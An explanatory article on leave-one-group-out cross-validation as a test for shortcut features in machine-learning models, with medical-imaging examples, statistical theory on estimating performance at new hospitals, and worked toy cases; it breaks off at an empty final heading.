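# Leave-one-group-out cross-validation as a test for shortcut features in learned models

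## Shortcut features and how the test works

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation is a way to test a model trained on data from several sources, such as X-rays from several hospitals or recordings from several people. A researcher trains the model on all the groups but one, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The results help to judge how well the model would work at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. They are also a check for shortcut features, which predict the label in the data at hand but not in other settings with the same task.

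### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

An often-cited shortcut feature is the chest drain in X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition with this tube, which lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network reached an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist on the team then looked through the errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed had no drain. After the radiologist labelled the test images for drains, the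 team found that the AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

In that test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. If no other patient had one, a program that detected only drains would score 0.90, which is better than the network did. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The program would therefore be useless in a hospital, because the patients who need the diagnosis have not been treated yet and so have no drain.

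A network may score higher on drained lungs without using the drain, since drained lungs may differ from undrained ones in other ways. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They trained a network of the same type on images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, selected so that 75% of the collapsed lungs came with a drain and 75% of the other cases came without. On test images where every collapsed lung had a drain and no other case did, the AUROC was 0.995. When this pattern was reversed, it was 0.23, far below chance, so the network was mostly ranking drained patients without a collapsed lung above undrained patients with one. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary data, because they skewed the training data on purpose and had only 100 test images, but its direction is hard to explain without the drain. Classifiers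 built on two newer large pretrained medical image models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, were also affected, with AUROC falling from about 0.9 to 0.57 and 0.64.

### Core features, shortcut features and groups

The opposite of a shortcut feature is a core feature, one whose relation to the label holds in every setting that the task should cover. For pneumothorax, the visible edge of the collapsed lung is a core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the distinction formally. Write y for the label and divide the model's input into a core part c and a spurious part s. Then s is a shortcut feature if

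- in training, P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c), so that s adds information about the label to what c already provides;
- in deployment, P(y | c, s) = P(y | c), so that s adds nothing.

The definition concerns the data, so a test has to determine whether a particular model relies on s. The definition also depends on the intended deployment. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of birds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background is a shortcut for classifying the bird but a core feature for classifying the habitat. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection creates, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

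Papers on shortcut features also use the terms spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, the last after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. Here, "group" means a set of examples that share an origin or category, such as a hospital, a person, a region, a dataset or a type of attack. Many papers call this an "environment" or "domain" instead. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use "group" differently, for a combination of label and spurious attribute, such as collapsed lungs without a drain. Researchers must already know what the shortcut is to form groups in that sense. Much of the appeal of leave-one-group-out cross-validation is that it requires only a record of where each example came from.

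### Why random splits miss a shortcut

Ordinary cross-validation ignores groups. *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts called folds. Each fold in turn is used to test a model trained on the other k − 1, and the k test scores are averaged. Random-split cross-validation assigns examples to folds at random, so every group ends up in both the training and the test data.

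Cross-validation with random folds works well against ordinary overfitting, because a model that has merely memorised its training examples does badly on the fold it has not trained on. A shortcut passes the same check because it is a real regularity in the data. If 80% of the collapsed lungs in a collection have a drain, then about 80% of those in each random fold have one too, and a rule based on drains does as well on the test fold as it did in training. Using more folds or adding more images from the same collection will not help. Getting the same score on repeated splits does not rule out a shortcut either, since *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that an estimate can be stable and still measure the wrong thing.

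*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answers on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

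### The procedure

They could do this because they knew which feature to vary. Leave-one-group-out cross-validation is for the more common case in which nobody knows which feature is the shortcut, and it relies on the groups differing in that feature.

1. Choose the grouping. Decide what will be new when the model is in use (a person, a hospital, a kind of input) and give every example a group label accordingly.
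2. Pick one group and set all of its examples aside.
3. Train the model on the other groups. Every step that learns from data, including normalisation, feature selection and tuning, must use those groups only.
4. Test the model on the group set aside and record the score.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next group, until each has been out once.
6. Report the score of every group with its size, and only then an average.

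With ten hospitals, this means training ten models. Researchers often get step 3 wrong by picking the most predictive features from the whole dataset before splitting by group, which lets the test labels influence the model. With thousands of noise features and a few dozen examples, some features will match the labels by luck. In a constructed example of this problem, Baygin and colleagues got 93.3% accuracy when they selected features using all the data and 51.7%, about chance, when they repeated the selection inside each training set.

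Step 6 matters because an average score can hide the model's failure at one hospital. Some groups will contain only one class, such as a clinic that sent in only sick patients. AUROC is undefined for those groups, so the researcher needs another measure for them.

### The held-out gap

A low score on a left-out hospital may simply mean that the hospital has difficult patients. To find out what leaving it out has cost, one has to compare two scores on the same group. The held-out gap for a group g is

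gap(g) = score on g after training on the other groups and part of g − score on g after training on the other groups only.

Suppose a model averages 0.90 in random-split cross-validation and scores 0.80 on hospital C when C is left out. If the model scores only 0.82 on C's patients even after training on other patients from C, the held-out gap is 0.02. Most of the 0.10 difference is then due to C's cases being hard for any model of this kind, rather than to C being new to the model.

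To get the random-split score for each group, the researcher only needs to run cross-validation with random folds and score each group's examples separately. The training sets for the two scores should be similar in size. If hospital C holds 40% of the data, leaving it out removes far more training examples than leaving out a random tenth, and the smaller training set may lower the score by itself. The random split should also keep all images of one patient in the same fold. Otherwise the model is tested on patients it saw in training, which can raise the random-split score and widen the gap between the two scores.

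### Leakage and shortcuts

That other fault is leakage, in which information about the test examples gets into the training. The simplest case is a test image with a near-copy in the training data. Medical scans are prone to leakage because one patient contributes many similar images. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart MRI, compares published papers and reports accuracy above 95% when test images were selected at random, but 60–90% when no patient was in both the training and test sets. The papers also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough. Deleting identical files is not enough to prevent leakage. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* lists overlaps that this check misses, including neighbouring slices of one scan, recompressed copies and separate images of one patient.

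Leakage makes the score wrong even for new patients from the same hospitals, whereas with a shortcut the random-split score may be correct for those patients and wrong only for patients elsewhere. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, from a widely used set of children's chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. They gave a simple classifier the image dimensions, file size, compression settings and other file properties, but no part of the picture. In five-fold cross-validation within the training images, after exact duplicates were removed, its balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on sick and on normal cases) was 0.992. On the dataset's official test images it was 0.496, which is about chance. They conclude that the two classes of training image had been stored or processed differently. The experiment shows that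 this difference is available to an image-reading network, but not that any network uses it. The drop is also not a held-out gap, because the two scores come from different images. To measure that gap, they would have had to train on some of the official test images as well and score the rest, which would also have shown whether file properties predict pneumonia there at all.

Leakage and shortcuts can overlap. A classifier that recognises a person's brain signals and reproduces that person's diagnosis is exploiting an overlap between training and test data, but it is also following a rule that works only for people in the training set. Baygin and colleagues count both repeated patients and hospital signatures as leakage. Distinguishing the two faults is still useful because a cleaner split fixes leakage, while a shortcut calls for different data or a different model. One way to tell them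 apart is to split the data by progressively larger units. Splitting by patient instead of by image removes the overlap between patients. If the score drops again when the data are split by hospital, repeated patients cannot be the reason.

### What to leave out

Researchers in many fields have arrived at the same procedure and named it after whatever they leave out.

| Name | Group | Where the name is common |
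|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-subject-out | One person | Brain recordings, wearable sensors |
| Leave-one-site-out, leave-one-center-out | One hospital or laboratory | Multi-hospital medical studies |
| Leave-one-domain-out | One domain, such as photographs or sketches | Machine-learning research on new domains |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One whole dataset | Text classifiers, detectors for language models |
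| Leave-one-cluster-out | One cluster that an algorithm finds among the inputs | Materials science |

The test has other names. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) uses "leave-source-out" for heart recordings, and *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses "source-aware splits". *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) quotes Geras and Sutton, who were already calling it "a common procedure" in 2013.

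The same procedure covers two rather different experiments. In most of these variants, the group is a source, such as a hospital. A new hospital has different scanners, staff and mix of patients, but a collapsed lung is the same thing there, so a model that relies on core features should still work. In other variants, the group is a category of content, as when a developer leaves one type of attack out of the training data for an attack detector. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) comes close to this second kind. All its pressure recordings come from one experimental setting, and the test leaves out one combination of gas and liquid flow speeds at a time. When the group is a category of content, the core features themselves may be partly new, so a model that uses no shortcut can still fail on the missing category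 because nothing in its training data resembled it.

The choice of groups also determines which shortcuts the test can reveal. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Leaving out a hospital breaks this shortcut but not one based on chest drains, which doctors use everywhere. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the Stanford images and tested it both there and on CXR14, which comes from another institution. The overall AUROC fell from 0.81 at Stanford to 0.74 on CXR14, but the drain shortcut still worked, and the gap between drained and undrained lungs grew from 0.85 against 0.77 to 0.81 against 0.66.

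Researchers infer from a large held-out gap that the model relied on a shortcut, although a gap can have other causes. They also infer from good scores on all the left-out groups that the model will work in a setting that none of the groups came from. This second inference can fail if every group has the same shortcut, as hospitals do with chest drains.

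## What a held-out-group score estimates

Predicting how a model will do at a new hospital from its scores at old ones is an inference from a sample to a population, and the sample consists of hospitals. Let K be their number, and let S_g be the score on group g of the model that a training procedure produces from the other K − 1 groups. The leave-one-group-out estimate is the average

Ŝ = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_K) / K.

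### The meta-distribution

What this average estimates depends on where the groups come from. The usual assumption has two stages. First there is a population of possible groups, the meta-distribution, written μ. Each group is an independent draw from μ and has its own probability distribution over inputs and labels, which for a hospital reflects its patients, scanners and labelling habits. The examples are then draws from the group's own distribution. If this holds, S_g is the score of a procedure that trained on K − 1 groups from μ and then met another group from μ for the first time. The same is true for every g, so

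E[Ŝ] = expected score on a new group from μ, after training on K − 1 groups from μ.

The groups need not resemble each other. In *Finding lost DG*, a theoretical paper on domain generalisation (learning from some groups to predict in others), Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) let both the inputs and their relation to the labels vary between groups. On that basis they call the leave-one-group-out estimate unbiased. Scores on new examples from known groups are too optimistic an estimate of the same quantity.

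The framework goes back to a 2011 conference paper, which Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues extended in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017). They credit the two-stage model to earlier work by Baxter. Their motivating case was flow cytometry. A machine measures individual cells in a blood sample, and a pathologist then marks the cells of one type by hand. The measurements differ between patients for biological and technical reasons, so each patient has a separate distribution. But nearly every cell type tends to be consistently high or consistently low on most measurements across patients, so it is reasonable to treat past and future patients as draws from one μ. Blanchard and colleagues therefore defined a classifier's error as an average over new patients, whereas an ordinary analysis would average over new cells from the patients already sampled.

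Nobody knows μ, so in practice the observed groups stand in for it, as Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*. They work with multilevel models, in which each group has some parameters of its own, so the two kinds of prediction are easy to distinguish. For a new patient at a known hospital, the model can use the parameters learned for that hospital. For a new hospital it has none, so it must average over the values that are plausible given the other hospitals.

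The choice of groups also determines which population μ is. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested how well models of risk-taking carry over from one pool of experimental subjects to another, using 44 pools from 14 papers, with 30 pools from a single paper. If each pool is a group, μ is a population of further pools, many from papers already in the data, whereas if each paper is a group, μ is a population of new papers. Andrews and colleagues ran the analysis both ways and got similar results, though that isn't guaranteed. If five of a team's six hospitals belong to one network and share scanners and protocols, the team has closer to two groups than six for estimating performance at hospitals outside the network. In some fields, researchers dispute whether the target is a population of groups at all, for example when ecologists map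 one fixed area.

### A procedure, not the final model

The team normally trains a final model on all the groups and puts that model into use. It does not use any of the K models whose scores are averaged in Ŝ, and Ŝ differs from the final model's expected score in two ways.

The final model trains on one more group than each tested model, so it will usually do a little better. This difference hardly matters with thirty groups, but with three, each tested model trains on two groups and the final model on three, so Ŝ may be noticeably pessimistic.

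The other difference exists even with equal amounts of data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of the same procedure over many datasets of that size. Most people who run cross-validation want the first, but Bates and colleagues showed that they get an estimate of the second. They proved that, for least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise and fixed inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Cross-validation on another dataset with the same inputs and separately generated outcomes would therefore be just as informative about that model's error. The proof covers only this case and examples without groups, but Bates and colleagues cite earlier observations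 that cross-validation tracks the error of a particular model only weakly.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, try to estimate the error of one particular model. They test the model on data kept out of its training, then adjust the result towards the scores of models from other random splits, with a larger adjustment when the test set is small. On bicycle-rental data, with 80 training examples and 220 test examples, this reduced the average mistake in estimating the model's error from about 2,050 to 1,925, where the error itself was 17,665. The gain is small, and the method needs test data that the model has not seen. If a final model is trained on every available hospital, there are no such data until another hospital joins.

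### Six hospitals

Suppose six hospitals, when left out in turn, score 0.91, 0.88, 0.90, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.62. The mean is 0.843. The standard deviation between hospitals is 0.111, and dividing it by √6 gives a standard error of about 0.045. Multiplying the standard error by 2.57, the t value for K − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, gives a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.96. This follows a known method for data in a few large clusters, which is to make one estimate per cluster and then treat those estimates as the data. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical economists, attributes the method to Ibragimov and Müller.

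The number of patients has not come into this calculation at all. If the scores are accuracies and each hospital has 1,000 patients, it is tempting to treat the data as 6,000 independent predictions. The standard error would then be 0.005 and the interval 0.83 to 0.85. That interval would suit a new sample of patients from the same six hospitals. For new hospitals it is far too narrow, as the variance of the mean shows. If the groups are independent and have n examples each,

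Var(Ŝ) = (σ_b² + σ_w² / n) / K,

where σ_b² is the variance of the true scores between groups and σ_w² the variance between examples within a group. More examples shrink only the second term. In the six hospitals that term makes up about 1% of the total, so even an unlimited supply of patients from them would leave the standard error at 0.045. Halving it would take about 24 hospitals.

Theory that assumes nothing about the shape of μ leads to the same conclusion but is more pessimistic. Li and colleagues bound a model's expected error on new groups by its error on the training groups plus several further terms. Some of these shrink with the total number of examples, but one of them, 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2K), depends only on the number of groups, K, and on δ, where the bound fails with probability at most 2δ. With six groups and δ = 0.05, this term is 1.66. The error itself cannot exceed 1, so the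 bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 groups. Error on real problems is usually lower than such bounds allow, but very few studies have even hundreds of hospitals.

Differences between groups also affect the expected score. In simulations with clustered data, *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) found that the error on new clusters rose as the clusters became more variable.

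### Why even the wide interval is unreliable

The interval from 0.73 to 0.96 depends heavily on one hospital. If the team had recruited only the first five, the mean would have been 0.888 and the interval 0.86 to 0.91. The same method's wider interval for a single new hospital, 0.83 to 0.95, would also have excluded the sixth hospital's score of 0.62. Scores from a few groups can look consistent because the sample doesn't include an outlier. The t interval works best when the group scores are roughly normally distributed, and Müller (2020) points out in *A More Robust t-Test* that moderately heavy tails can make it unreliable in small samples. He adds that with clustered data the sample size is the number of clusters. In *Refined Cluster Robust Inference*, Gafarov and Ura (2026) offer a correction for the t-statistics of regression coefficients and report that it helps with as few as 10 clusters,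 which is still more than the six hospitals here.

A further problem is that the six scores are not independent. Any two of the six models share four of their five training hospitals, and every hospital that serves as a test set also helps to train the other five models. If the sixth hospital labels its images differently, it may get a low score when left out and also pull down the scores of the rest. Write v for the variance of one group's score and c for the covariance between the scores of two groups, and assume that both are the same throughout. Then the true variance of the mean is

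v/K + (K − 1)c/K,

whereas the usual estimate, the squared standard error, comes to (v − c)/K on average. It is too small by exactly c. If the correlation between scores were 0.2, the standard error for the six hospitals would be about 0.07 instead of 0.045, and the interval would run from 0.66 to above 1.

One run of cross-validation can't determine how large c is. Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that a single run can't give an unbiased estimate of the variance. In their simulation of ordinary cross-validation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

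Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that valid intervals exist for large samples if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that changing one example hardly changes the model. Their intervals are for the average error of the models trained in the folds, a narrower target than performance over new training sets. Stability is often plausible with thousands of examples. But if the units are six hospitals, the sample is small and removing one may change the model a good deal.

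With so few groups, the individual scores are more informative than any interval, so Baygin and colleagues report the observed range. In their constructed example, three medical centres give accuracies of 89%, 80% and 61%. They note that a t interval can go beyond the possible values of the measure, and in this example it would run from 41% to 112%.

### Mean, pooled and worst-group scores

The plain mean weights every hospital equally, so it estimates the expected score at a new hospital. A team can also pool all the held-out predictions and compute one score from them, which weights each hospital by its number of patients. Baygin and colleagues describe this as the score for a random example from a new group, which is useful if the group sizes in the data reflect those in future use.

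The mean and the pooled accuracy can differ widely. Suppose the first five hospitals have 1,000 patients each. If the sixth has 100, the pooled accuracy is 0.88 and barely reflects the failure there. If it has 5,000, the pooled accuracy is 0.75. The mean is 0.843 in both cases. The mean is more relevant to a company deciding whether to sell to one more hospital of unknown size, while a health service that wants to know how many patients will get a wrong diagnosis needs the pooled accuracy.

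Pooling causes an extra problem with AUROC, because the pooled score compares patients from different hospitals, whose predictions come from different models. Suppose the model for hospital A gives healthy patients 0.1 and sick ones 0.3, while the model for hospital B gives them 0.6 and 0.9. Each model ranks its own patients perfectly, so both AUROCs are 1. But if A has as many sick patients as B and as many healthy ones, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, since every sick patient at A ranks below every healthy patient at B. Averaging the separate AUROCs avoids this problem.

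Neither average shows how much the groups vary. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, based on brain recordings of 30 people, the mean accuracy is 71%, but individual accuracies range from 50% (chance) to 95%.

The worst-group score, 0.62 in the hospital example, shows the procedure's worst failure among the groups tested. It does not estimate the worst possible score, because adding groups can lower the minimum but never raise it. A study with thirty hospitals will tend to report a lower minimum than a study with six, even if their models are equally good. Small groups are also more likely to have the lowest score by chance. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 0.85 at a hospital will often score 0.75 on a sample of 20 patients there.

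The minimum does allow a rough forecast. If a fixed model meets seven hospitals from the same μ, each of them is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the seventh scores below all of the first six is 1 in 7. In leave-one-group-out cross-validation the model changes from group to group, which complicates the argument. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, deal with this for models that predict a number:

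1. For each left-out group, find the size of error that covers, say, 90% of its examples.
2. Take a high quantile of these sizes across the groups.
3. Around each new prediction, draw an interval wide enough to allow for an error of that size by any of the K models.

Such intervals provably cover at least 90% of the examples in a new group with a probability that the user chooses. The number of groups limits how high that probability can be. Six groups allow at most 6/7, or about 86%, and 95% requires at least 19 groups.

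A low quantile of the group scores is a compromise between their mean and their minimum. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes training models to do well with high probability over the meta-distribution, rather than on average or in the worst case. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error on a new subject pool by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to that pool. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, a standard economic model of risky choice, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. The random forest therefore had much larger errors at the 95th percentile despite matching prospect theory at the 5th, even though it had been slightly better than the economic models on most pools when trained and tested within the same pool.

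### Choosing settings with the held-out groups

So far we have assumed that the training procedure was fixed in advance. In practice, researchers often try several model types, feature sets and settings, and keep whichever gets the best leave-one-group-out score. That score is then too high, because it reflects luck as well as quality. Baygin and colleagues work out a simple case with an ordinary test set. Fifty models that all have a true accuracy of 86% are tested on the same 200 cases. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score 91.2% on average.

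Picking the setting with the highest score can inflate that score more when there are few groups. If ten equally good settings had independent errors with a standard error of 0.045, as for the six hospitals, the highest score would be about 0.07 too high on average. The actual bias is normally smaller because all the settings are tested on the same hospitals, and a difficult hospital lowers every score. The remaining bias comes from picking a setting that happens to suit these six hospitals.

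Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied the bias with data in which the two classes did not differ at all, so that any apparent skill was false. Their remedy was nested cross-validation. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the same method back to the statistician Stone, who had already separated choosing a model from assessing it. For groups it works as follows:

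1. Leave out hospital 1.
2. Among hospitals 2 to 6, run a complete leave-one-group-out cross-validation for every candidate setting, and choose the setting with the best average.
3. Train on hospitals 2 to 6 with that setting, and score the model on hospital 1.
4. Repeat with each of the other hospitals left out, choosing the setting afresh each time.

The average of the six scores from step 3 estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, which may differ between rounds. With 20 candidate settings, the procedure requires training 606 models, compared with 120 for the simple version. The inner models also train on only four hospitals, which makes the choice of setting noisier.

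The inner loop should leave out whole groups too. If it splits examples at random, the final score is still valid, because hospital 1 was not used to choose the settings. But the procedure will favour settings that do well at known hospitals, including settings that make more use of shortcuts. Li and colleagues argue from their bound that a model meant for new groups should be simpler than one meant for known groups, and that leaving out groups is the better way to choose its complexity. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced the DomainBed benchmark, had instead recommended choosing on held-out examples from known groups. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* also cites a 2014 study in which the ranking of learning methods changed when the test moved from known clusters to new ones.

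Nesting is not always worth the extra computation. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets and found that simple cross-validation generally picked an algorithm about as good as the nested version did, provided there were few settings to tune. This finding applies only to picking an algorithm, and they accept that the simple version's score is biased. A team that fixed every setting before it looked at the data has no selection bias to remove. Nesting also does not protect a team that changes its model because hospital 6 did badly in the outer scores and then reruns the test. After a few rounds, the held-out groups have become part of the development data.

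### When future groups differ from past ones

Everything above depends on the new group coming from the same μ as the old ones, and often it doesn't. Hospitals that share data for research tend to be large teaching hospitals, while those that buy the finished product may be small rural ones. Andrews and colleagues mention a documented case from economics in which the sites chosen for energy-saving experiments had characteristics correlated with the size of the effect. In such cases Ŝ is still a good estimate for the population that supplied the data. Adding more hospitals of the same kind makes it more precise but no closer to the score at the rural ones, and this problem can't be detected from the scores.

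Andrews and colleagues also work out how much a limited difference costs. Their basic result concerns a model trained on r of the K observed groups and tested on a new one. The probability that its error stays below the τ-quantile of the errors already observed between groups is at least

τ(K − r)/(K + 1).

Training on one of their 44 subject pools at a time, with τ = 0.95, gives a guaranteed probability of 0.91. In leave-one-group-out, the number of training groups r is K − 1, so with six hospitals the guarantee drops to at most 1/7. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't guarantee that when each training set leaves only one group to test on.

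Suppose future groups come from a different meta-distribution, in which no kind of group is more than Γ times as common, or as rare, as in the old one. The analyst must first reweight the observed errors so that groups typical of the new population count for more. The K + 1 in the formula then becomes K + Γ². For the 44 pools, the guarantee falls to 0.85 if Γ is 2 and to 0.59 if Γ is 5. The correct weights are rarely known, so in practice the analyst would have to use the least favourable weights that Γ allows, which also raises the error limit.

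Sometimes the data include earlier changes of the same type as the upcoming one. Andrews and colleagues point out that training a model before a policy change and using it afterward violates the assumption, but their method still works if the analyst has several independent before-and-after pairs. Each pair counts as one group. A hospital team worried about new scanners could likewise train on images from before each past replacement and test on images from after it. Without such pairs, the forecast depends on a value of Γ that the analyst cannot estimate from the data. If the new hospital is of a kind that the old population never produces, no finite Γ is large enough, and the past scores put no limit on the model's error there.

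## When a drop reveals a shortcut and when it does not

The score on a left-out hospital can be low even if the final model does not rely on a shortcut, and the scores on all left-out hospitals can be good even if it does. Both can happen in an example small enough to work out by hand.

### A shortcut that reverses at one hospital

Three hospitals, A, B and C, contribute equal numbers of chest X-rays, half of them from sick patients. Each image has two yes-or-no features that a learner can use. The core feature is a medical sign that gives the right answer for 75% of patients at every hospital. The shortcut is a mark in the corner of the image. Staff at A and B mostly mark the X-rays of sick patients, so the rule "marked means sick" is right for 90% of patients at A and 80% at B. Staff at C mostly mark the X-rays of healthy patients, so the rule is right for only 10% there. The learner counts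 how often each feature is right in its training data and uses only the better one.

When C is left out, the mark is right for 85% of the training patients, so the learner uses it instead of the medical sign and scores 10% at C. The mark is right for only 45% of the training patients when A is left out and 50% when B is left out, so the learner uses the medical sign both times and scores 75%. Across all three hospitals, the mark is right for 60% of patients, so the final model, which is trained on all three, also uses the medical sign.

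The held-out gap at C is 65 points, because a model also trained on a good part of C's data would score 75% there. (Just under a third of C's patients is enough to make it switch away from the shortcut.) The gap reflects a shortcut in the model trained on A and B, but the final model, which goes into use, does not rely on that shortcut. The average of the three held-out scores, 53%, is also far below the 75% that the final model would get at a new hospital. The gap still shows that the training procedure will produce a model that uses a shortcut if the shortcut works at every training hospital. The final model may well use some other shortcut that works at all three.

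Colored MNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits, has the same structure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes its colour as helping in two groups and misleading in the third. Real networks don't choose a single feature, though. Since the mark is still right for 60% of all patients, a model that can combine features would rely on it partly.

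The mark was right more often than the core feature in the training data, but a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the core features are always right. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed this with the task of telling the first five handwritten digits from the last five. They prepared the images so that a linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly, then added one input that imitated a background colour. At test time this colour always indicated the wrong class. The more often it had agreed with the label in training, the lower the classifier's test accuracy. They attribute the problem to the uneven numbers of training examples with and without the usual colour, which affect both the boundary that best fits the data and how training approaches it. A held-out gap is therefore not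 evidence that the core features were too weak for the task.

### A shortcut that all the hospitals share

Now suppose that staff at C also mark sick patients, so that the mark is right for 90%, 80% and 85% of patients at the three hospitals. The learner picks the mark whichever hospital is left out, so it gets those same scores. Training on part of the left-out hospital would not change the scores, so all three gaps are zero. The final model relies entirely on the mark, and it could score 10% at a fourth hospital that marks its healthy patients instead.

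In this case the shortcut even raises the test score. The model that uses the mark would average 85% on the left-out hospitals, compared with 75% for a model restricted to the medical sign. A team that picked the model with the higher score would pick the wrong one for the fourth hospital.

The mark would not count as a shortcut if the model were used only at hospitals that mark their sick patients, but we can't tell from the three hospitals in the data what other hospitals do.

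### New content at one hospital

The opposite error is also possible, because a drop can appear when the data contain no shortcut. Suppose the mark is removed from all the images, and hospital C, unlike the others, also takes a side view of each patient. This view shows a second medical sign that is right for 95% of patients. The learner uses this sign wherever it is visible, provided it has seen enough examples to learn what the sign means. After training on some of C's patients, it scores 95% on the rest. After training on A and B alone, it has to rely on the first sign and scores 75% on C's patients, a held-out gap of 20 points.

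The second sign is available at only some hospitals, but it is a valid basis for a diagnosis wherever it appears. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) notes that earlier work typically assumed that a model needs only features that are stable across domains. It considers real tasks in which some domain-dependent features are useful and a model should keep them.

The size of the score can help distinguish a reversed shortcut from missing content. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, guessing gives 50%. A model that scores 10% has learned something whose link to the disease is reversed at the new hospital, whereas missing content only removes information and would normally leave the model at chance or above. A hospital that records its labels the other way round would also produce a score of 10%, so checking the labels first is worthwhile. If the mark were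 uninformative at C, the model trained on A and B would score 50% there, and that score alone would not show whether the cause was a useless shortcut or unfamiliar content.

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) similarly criticize benchmarks for reporting poor performance on new domains without showing which of several factors caused it. They propose dividing the error into separate components.

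### What has to be true for the test to work

A shortcut causes a low held-out score only if it predicts the label well enough in the training groups for the learner to use it, and its relation to the label weakens or reverses in the group left out. The mark meets both conditions when its relation to the label reverses at hospital C and C is left out, but it fails the second when all three hospitals follow the same practice.

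Even when both conditions hold, the low score may not appear as a held-out gap. The table adds two more sets of numbers for the mark.

| Mark is right at A, B, C | Held-out scores | Held-out gaps | Final model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 10% | 75%, 75%, 10% | 0, 0, 65 | Medical sign |
| 90%, 80%, 85% | 90%, 80%, 85% | 0, 0, 0 | Mark |
| 95%, 95%, 60% | 95%, 95%, 60% | 0, 0, 0 | Mark |
| 95%, 95%, 50% | 75%, 75%, 50% | 20, 20, 0 | Mark |

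If the mark is right for 95% of patients at A and B and 60% at C, it is so useful at A and B that the learner relies on it even when C's patients are in the training data. The learner therefore scores 60% at C whether or not C is held out, and the gap is zero. C looks like a hospital with difficult patients, although the medical sign would have been right for 75% of them. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of difficult cases, but here it also removes the effect of the shortcut.

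Suppose the mark is right for 95% of patients at A, 95% at B and 50% at C. The test correctly signals that the final model relies on the mark, but the gaps appear at A and B, where the mark works, and not at C, where it is useless. If A is left out, the mark is right for only 72.5% of the remaining patients, so the learner switches to the medical sign and its score at A falls from 95% to 75%. The same happens at B. A researcher should therefore look at the scores of the individual groups as well as the gaps.

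### The formal condition

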